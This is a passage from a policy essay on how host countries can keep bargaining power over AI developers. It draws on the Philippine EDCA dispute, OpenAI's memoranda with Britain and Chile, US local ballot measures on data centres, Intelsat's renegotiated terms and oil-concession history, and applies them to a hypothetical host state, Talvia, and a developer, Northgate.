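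In 2014 Aquino's son, President Benigno Aquino III, signed an agreement that let American troops rotate through Philippine military bases. He signed it as an executive agreement, without seeking the Senate's concurrence. The Senate declared the following year that its concurrence was required, and Saguisag joined the people challenging the agreement in court. The Philippine Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in January 2016 and later heard a renewed argument that the agreement was really a treaty. Dissenting that July in *G.R. No. 212426*, Leonardo-De Castro (2016) insisted that the constitution plainly required a Senate vote. The agreement still stood, which suggests that a right to vote on treaties protects people poorly if a president can get much the same result by calling the document something else.

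### The memoranda with Britain and Chile

OpenAI's agreements with Britain and Chile are even less formal. Both are memoranda of understanding, which describe what the parties hope to do together but do not legally commit them to it.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July 2025. The document is short and does not name its drafters. The two sides agree to look for ways to use advanced AI across government, including in justice, defence and education. They may also explore a role for OpenAI in British data-centre zones and share more technical information about the risks of its models. By its own terms, the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and Parliament did not vote on it.

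Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a similar memorandum with Sam Altman in California in November 2026. According to OpenAI, the partners will explore using AI in the ministry's administration, training civil servants and helping start-ups, with no commitment to invest or buy anything. The US Commerce Department supports the partnership through a programme that promotes American AI exports, so OpenAI's home government is involved without being a party.

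Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) reports that a joint committee is expected to meet monthly at first and will decide which public bodies and uses to prioritize. The initial phase is free. According to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026), public bodies that want specific projects later will have to pay for them, but the announcement gave no prices.

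No report of the Chilean memorandum mentions a vote in Congress. Cooperativa's *Los vínculos previos entre la ministra Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026) recounts that some members of parliament joined Lincolao's official trip to Washington in September, when the talks with OpenAI intensified. Their presence on the trip did not amount to approval of the memorandum. Britain published its memorandum in full, but Chile had not released its own when ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reported that Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, had formally asked the minister for a copy.

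The British memorandum mentioned infrastructure but gave Britain no right to insist that OpenAI build any, and OpenAI later shelved its data-centre project there, Stargate UK. In Chile, the partners still have to agree on the details.

Critics in both countries complained about secrecy and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the British agreement "very thin on detail" and asked what public data OpenAI could use, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. The British technology department replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any purchases would go through the usual process. Lincolao made the same defence in La Nación's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI y descarta intercambio de datos* (2026), saying that a memorandum is for exploring and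 talking and that a government hands over data only when it buys something or holds a tender.

This is a good answer to the demand for a vote, because the memoranda create no new obligations between the two sides, and legislatures don't have time to vote on every statement of good intentions. But if the memorandum commits Chile to nothing, OpenAI cannot later cite it as Chile's consent to a usage policy or an audit.

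The complaint about secrecy stands even if the text binds nobody. A government has less reason to hide a non-binding text than one that contains prices or security arrangements, and Britain published a very similar document.

Yeomans also objected that the joint committee would let a supplier help define what the state needs before any tender. Suppose the committee chooses ten agencies and OpenAI trains 5,000 of their staff for free. When the agencies later hold a tender, OpenAI's rivals will have to compete with a product the staff already know. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a similar problem with a British agreement with Google. A government source told The Guardian that the agreement had not gone to public tender because no money was changing hands. Spending rules may therefore apply only after a country has become used to one supplier.

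A legislature could deal with this by requiring a vote on any arrangement that would be hard to reverse, whatever the document is called. It might let ministries run small trials freely but require approval before hospitals or police forces adopt a system that would take more than six months to replace. Under that rule, Talvia's parliament would have voted on Northgate's contract before the hospitals came to rely on it. Members might have approved it anyway, but they would have had to discuss the amendment clause in public. Ministers would also have found it harder to overlook the risks, as many officials did when they signed investment treaties.

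### The people who live beside the data centre

A national vote can still impose a data centre's burdens on a community where most people rejected them. In the United States, many towns can decide for themselves. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before officials could approve large industrial projects.

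Some measures banned data centres outright, and others capped their electricity use, often at 25 megawatts. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that some required elected officials to get public approval before allowing a project. This requirement comes closest to a right to consent. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote could lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

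Conflict between residents and their representatives was especially open in Piqua, Ohio. In November 2025 its city commissioners approved a data centre for Meta. A year later, residents voted two to one to ban data centres in the city and removed three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. The commissioners had the legal power to approve the project, but many residents evidently thought they had misused it.

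Removing officials does not necessarily undo what they approved. State law often protects projects that already have permission, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that Ohio's permitted projects will largely go ahead. A right to refuse is therefore much more useful before officials sign than afterwards.

Two days after the election, OpenAI published its National Community Compact. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) reports that the company had worked on it for months, drawing partly on conversations with residents and officials in several states. OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity, to publish information about their water use and noise, and to set local hiring goals. It also promised to stop using most non-disclosure agreements with public officials,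 although *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) notes exceptions for security and trade secrets.

These promises could help residents make an informed choice. Residents can't judge a project sensibly if their officials have agreed to keep its water use secret. But the Compact covers only future sites that OpenAI itself owns and operates, according to *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* in The Indian Express. It may therefore do little for people in Saline, Michigan, who have complained about a project OpenAI is already pursuing there with Oracle.

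Shapero reports in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* that OpenAI also spoke of "giving residents a say while plans can still change". None of the commitments in these news reports would let residents stop a project. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that a company has to "get the community input", which is a promise to consult. Latin American governments have often made the same distinction between consulting indigenous communities and needing their consent.

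OpenAI's plans for southern Ohio are similar. It says it will meet residents, officials, schools and unions to shape an Ohio Community Compact that reflects local priorities "as the project moves forward". Residents may well influence hiring or water use, but the wording implies that the project will go ahead.

A town's legal power to refuse a project comes from zoning rules, city charters and ballot measures. A company can't create that power, but it can promise to respect a refusal. OpenAI could sign a contract with each town promising not to build if most voters opposed the project, and not to ask the state to overrule them. Residents could enforce that promise in court. OpenAI has urged lawmakers to adopt rules much like its existing commitments. Such laws would make its promises about bills and disclosure more reliable, but would not by themselves give anyone a veto.

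There are reasons to hesitate before giving every town a veto over data centres. Many people who never see a data centre use its services, and they would lose something if every town refused to host one. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. The National Law Review says that limits on new building could let the owners of existing data centres charge higher rents, so some large companies may gain from the refusals.

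But developers can respond by offering more. If a data centre is worth as much as its supporters believe, a company should be able to pay for quieter cooling, cheaper electricity or better schools until some town accepts. The first to accept may be the town that most needs the money or is least able to resist. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that American data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. A local veto would therefore work best alongside minimum standards on noise, water and pollution that apply everywhere, so that a poor town would not have to give up clean air to attract investment.

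People near Talvia's data centre may have no local vote, and a compact Northgate offered at home would not automatically apply to them. Talvia's government could write the same promises into its own contract and hold a local vote before construction began. It would have to do so early, because Northgate would have little reason to accept a vote on a building it had already paid for.

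## Whether the terms can be changed or left later

A country that failed to get good terms before construction may get another chance if it can reopen the contract later. Unequal first terms are easier to defend when the country has a real chance to renegotiate them. At the start of a venture, one side often has most of the expertise and takes most of the risk, so it can reasonably ask for more control. Talvia might let Northgate amend the usage policy on its own for three years but refuse to make that power permanent. Talvian officials could use those years to learn how the models behave and how Northgate uses its power. But a later negotiation helps Talvia only if it can bargain at least as well then as it can now.

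### How Intelsat's members reopened their agreement

Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began with terms that strongly favoured the United States and a promise to replace them. In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a global network with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. So they negotiated together for the best deal they could get. The United States kept developing countries out of the first talks because it expected them to want one vote each.

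The interim agreement opened for signature in August 1964 and appears in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Comsat managed the system, paid 61 percent of the costs and had the same share of the votes. Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each. New members could dilute these shares by only 17 percent in total, so Comsat would always keep just over half the votes.

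For major decisions, such as budgets and the choice of satellites, Comsat still needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so Comsat needed some European support too. If the members could not agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

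In return for this control, the United States agreed to renegotiate the terms later. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to convene a conference. The permanent arrangements had to let every member help set general policy. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position later. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

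The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for the new arrangements, but its terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so Comsat lost nothing when the talks ran late. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) substantially reduced American control. It created an assembly in which every state had one vote, although the assembly dealt mostly with general policy. A board of governors ran the satellites, with votes weighted by each member's use of them and capped at 40 percent for any governor. A decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so Comsat could no longer block one without at least three allies. Comsat's management contract was to end after six years. Whalen's *Aerosat, A Case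 Study of Failure* describes Comsat's unsuccessful search over the following decades for a role beyond selling Intelsat's services in the United States.

Members also gained more freedom to use other satellites. A country that wanted a separate international system had to consult the assembly about technical compatibility and economic harm to Intelsat, but the assembly could only make recommendations. Countries without their own rockets benefited less from this freedom. France and Germany needed an American launcher for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, and the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. Europe first launched its own Ariane rocket in 1979.

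Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country can accept a duty to renegotiate and then honour it, but weaker evidence that the duty alone produced the result. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the organisation's development to the interaction of technology and politics. The United States needed other countries to build ground stations and help allocate radio frequencies, and it wanted their goodwill during the Cold War. Northgate needs much less from Talvia than the United States needed from those countries.

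### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar organisation to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine founding countries would hire one or more companies to build the AGI. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. Talvia would not be a founder, but it could buy a share, or receive some of the profits if it agreed not to train large models without permission.

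The founding treaty would be temporary, and members would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This follows the example of Intelsat, whose smaller members waited because they expected to catch up. An AGI project's smaller members might instead become more dependent on the leader each year. If the project built AGI in 2032, the United States might have had the greatest influence over the world's most capable systems for five years before the others renegotiated.

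Forethought acknowledges the danger that the United States may be less willing to give up future influence if its dominance is growing. It also notes that AGI would have more important military uses than satellites, which makes sharing it harder, and that governments have so far had less to do with developing it. But the United States depends on Taiwan to make advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, whereas it needed no foreign technology to build satellites. This gives some allies bargaining power, but not a country that offers only land and electricity.

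Intelsat is an even weaker model for an ordinary contract with a developer. Its members owned the satellites together, and two-thirds of them had to approve a change to their operating agreement. Nobody could impose a new financial obligation on a member without its consent. Northgate's customers do not own Northgate, and it can amend their contracts without their approval.

### Oil concessions and the host's revenge

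Oil companies tried to prevent host governments from reopening the terms of their agreements, called concessions. The companies usually drafted these, and a government without geologists or oil lawyers could do little to challenge the wording. In 1901 Persia gave William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, rights to oil across most of the country for sixty years in return for some cash, some shares and 16 percent of the profits. Persia cancelled the concession in 1932. Its replacement was to last until 1993 and barred the government from changing the terms by legislation.

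Lawyers call this a stabilisation clause because it freezes the law that applies to the investment. An oil company with such a clause could refuse any change the host wanted. Northgate's amendment clause makes the rules easier to change, but it also leaves the company in control of revisions, because Northgate can make any change it wants itself.

Iran (formerly Persia) nationalised its oil industry in 1951. The British company that had run the industry organised a boycott. Iran held the wells and refinery throughout the boycott, but it could not find enough buyers for the oil, and exports collapsed. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and a group of foreign companies then took over production.

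International opinion was shifting in favour of the host countries. In 1962 the UN General Assembly voted 87 to 2 to adopt a resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. The resolution accepted that a state could nationalise foreign property in the public interest if it paid "appropriate compensation". It also declared that states should honour investment agreements "freely entered into", but did not explain how free a government had to be when it signed.

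Libya tested these principles in 1973 and 1974, when it nationalised concessions held by subsidiaries of Texaco and Standard Oil of California. Libya had issued the concessions on a standard form attached to its petroleum law, which it had prepared in consultation with oil companies. The form prohibited changes to the companies' rights without their consent. Libya refused to take part in arbitration, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a single arbitrator, the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy.

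In *Texaco v Libya* (1977), the arbitrator, Dupuy, held that a state can use its sovereignty to bind itself and that Libya had broken its promise. He ordered Libya to perform the contracts, whereas arbitrators in two similar cases against Libya awarded only damages. Libya did not give the oil concessions back, but it settled by supplying the companies with oil worth $152 million. The award supports the view that a hard bargain binds a state if it was not forced or deceived into it. The settlement suggests that a company with a good legal claim may still have to accept compensation instead of control.

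In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why host governments could so often demand better terms. He called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain". A company gets generous terms before it drills because nobody knows whether it will find oil. Once it has found oil and built wells and pipelines, most of the risk is gone, and the company, like the factory owner in Guzman's account of investment treaties, cannot take its investment away. The host's officials have also learned how the business works, so the government can raise taxes or take over the company.

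Some governments went as far as taking over foreign companies. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of expropriation in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 companies. His *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) reports that the number peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to 17 in 1979. By then, governments had taken over much of the oil and mining they wanted, and many had learned to tax and regulate foreign companies without owning them.

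These counts leave out the many governments that got higher taxes or royalties without seizing anything, so they understate how often power shifted. They also don't show whether a country was better off afterwards. In a later study of manufacturing, Kobrin found no steady shift of power to hosts like the one in natural resources. When a factory needs new technology from its parent company, the host has a continuing reason to treat that company well.

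### Whether a data centre would make the bargain obsolete

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests that something like Vernon's shift could happen. If much of the American AI industry came to rely on data centres abroad, the host states could gain influence over American decisions, and moving them would be very expensive. The paper discusses large facilities that train or develop frontier models. A country with one modest data centre among hundreds would have much less influence.

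AI data centres also differ from oil wells in ways that favour the company. Oil keeps its value in the ground, whereas chips lose value quickly as better ones replace them. Northgate can withdraw its models remotely. If Talvia seized the data centre, it could run open-weight models on the chips, but it would lose Northgate's models and probably its supply of new chips.

The developer's home government can add to this pressure. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, suggests that, after export controls on chips, the US government's most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad may be its authority over American companies that operate data centres there. A host that took over an American-run site would therefore be in dispute with both the company and the US government, and a settlement with the company might not satisfy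 the government.

The costs to Talvia and Northgate would change over time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so a 100-megawatt one would cost about $4 billion. Suppose Northgate spends that much in Talvia, with $2.5 billion going on chips that lose all their value evenly over five years and $1.5 billion on a building and equipment that last fifteen years. The table counts from the day the site opens, and the costs of moving Talvia's services are invented.

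| | At signing | Year two | Year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining value of Northgate's chips | Not yet bought | $1.5 billion | Almost nothing |
| Remaining value of building and equipment | Not yet built | $1.3 billion | $1 billion |
| Talvia's cost of moving its public services | None | $100 million | $300 million |

At signing, either side can walk away without losing anything it already has. Talvia's bargaining power comes from the extra profit Northgate would make by building there, which may be large if Talvia can connect a data centre to the grid quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. Talvia should use this advantage before it signs, because Northgate will not offer more for a fast grid connection it already has.

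In year two, Northgate has $2.8 billion tied up in Talvia, so Vernon's theory predicts that Talvia can demand better terms. When Northgate suspends the interior ministry's access, Talvia could threaten to restrict the site's electricity. But Northgate could respond by switching off the hospitals' models. Northgate would lose more money, but Talvia's government would probably give in sooner because patients would be waiting for treatment. Talvia's threat would be much more believable if its hospitals had a backup.

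By year five the original chips are nearly worthless, and Northgate has to decide whether to spend another $2.5 billion replacing them. This gives Talvia a chance to renegotiate. Northgate can invest elsewhere, but a new site might take a year longer to connect to the grid. Carnegie's estimate suggests that this delay could cost Northgate more than the $300 million Talvia would spend on moving its services. Talvia could therefore ask Northgate to drop the amendment clause in return for keeping the site and its electricity.

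This would work only if Talvia had not promised the electricity for twenty years at the start, and if Northgate's home government licensed the new chips. So a host may gain power when the chips need replacing. Unlike with many oilfields, the shift is not permanent, because the host soon needs the company to invest again.

### Promises from a developer that is getting stronger

Northgate might promise at signing to discuss fairer terms in year five. Even if the promise were sincere, Northgate could have less reason to keep it by then. At signing, Northgate might lose the whole deal if it refused an arbitrator. Five years later, Talvia would find it expensive to leave, while Northgate might have dozens of other customers and better models.

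A party's expected future power matters as much as its current power. Intelsat's members benefited from postponing the final terms because they expected to become stronger. A party that expects to become weaker should settle the important terms immediately and make any later improvement automatic. If Talvia agrees only to "good-faith talks" in year five, Northgate can attend the talks, reject every proposal and keep the original contract.

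Reputation gives Northgate a reason to keep its word. If it breaks a promise to Talvia while it is negotiating with twenty other countries, some of them may choose another developer or insist on stricter terms. This pressure is weaker if the broken promise is confidential, or if Northgate has already signed most of the customers it wants. Countries can increase the pressure by publishing their contracts and the reasons for any suspension.

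A company may also become unable to keep its promise. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier developers owe duties to their shareholders, creditors and home governments, and that heavy borrowing makes these developers financially fragile. A bankrupt Northgate could not provide five more years of service, and a buyer might want to run the company differently.

Governments face the same problem with each other. The United States long shared its satellite navigation system, GPS, with its allies, but kept the ability to deny them the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, at great expense. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies duplicate such systems because assurances about access are never fully credible, and they expect the problem to be worse for AI. Few countries could afford an AI equivalent of Galileo, but a less ambitious backup might let them rely less on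 a developer's promises.

### Ways to keep the terms open

An expiry date is the simplest remedy, but it can hurt the weaker party if it ends the whole contract. Talvia's hospitals would lose their service along with the terms Talvia disliked. A better contract would end Northgate's power to amend the rules after three years unless both sides renewed it, and would continue the service under the existing rules. Northgate would then have to offer something for a renewal. Intelsat's interim terms instead continued by default, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's weaker members lost much of their leverage when they stopped requiring renewals. Automatic expiry would also save Talvia from spending decades getting rid of Northgate's power, as Japan and China did with their unequal treaties.

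A notice period helps only if it is long enough for the customer to move. Members could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, although they still had to pay their share of existing commitments. Talvia's hospitals would need perhaps a year, and the service would have to stay unchanged until they had finished moving. As with smaller labs, Northgate would need an exception for dangerous misuse, but the exception should cover only the user responsible, not every public body in the country. No notice period would bind Northgate's home government, which could order a cut-off like the one in June 2026.

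Joint votes would give customers some control without letting any one of them block every change. Suppose twelve host states bought Northgate's services together and any four could reject an amendment. Northgate could still respond to a real danger if most of its customers agreed. A limit on the largest vote, like Intelsat's 40 percent cap, would stop one rich customer from deciding for the rest. But Talvia would have no veto, and it might lose a vote on the tracking ban, since the other countries could want it. It would then live under a rule its partners had helped to choose, which is better than one set by Northgate alone.

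Outside arbitration protects a party that has little support from other customers. Most countries have joined a 1958 United Nations convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so Talvia could pursue Northgate's assets in many places. Delay is a bigger difficulty than enforcement, since more than three years passed between Libya's first nationalisation decree against Texaco and Dupuy's award. An arbitrator would therefore need the power to keep Talvia's service running while the case continued. The contract would also have to limit Northgate's right to amend, because an arbitrator applying the clause as written might confirm that Northgate could do as it liked.

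All of these remedies depend on Northgate obeying a rule, so Talvia may also want to hold something valuable. Forethought's proposal for an AGI project would divide the encrypted model weights among the founding members and give each access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The newsletter version of the proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, says the United States might reject this and suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if others broke the agreement. Such arrangements could deter a powerful member from taking control, but one government's mistake could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

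Talvia could make the less drastic request that Northgate deposit $300 million with a neutral bank, enough to pay for moving Talvia's services in year five. Northgate would get the money back if it left without breaking its promises. If the deposit earned 5 percentage points less a year than Northgate could make elsewhere, it would cost Northgate $15 million a year, which is modest if Northgate expects to make $300 million more in Talvia than at its next-best site.

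Talvia should also own its fifth of the chips outright, keep copies of suitable open-weight models and practise switching to them, because money alone would not keep a hospital running right after a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They recommend keeping copies of the models because a government could restrict the websites that distribute them.

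A backup of this kind could work even if Northgate's home government caused the cut-off, provided nobody could disable the chips from abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that remote disabling and location locks would concentrate control in the few states that produce chips, and predicts that importing countries will resist these measures. If Talvia's chips had such a lock, Talvia could still need another government's permission to use them, even if it owned, housed and powered them itself.
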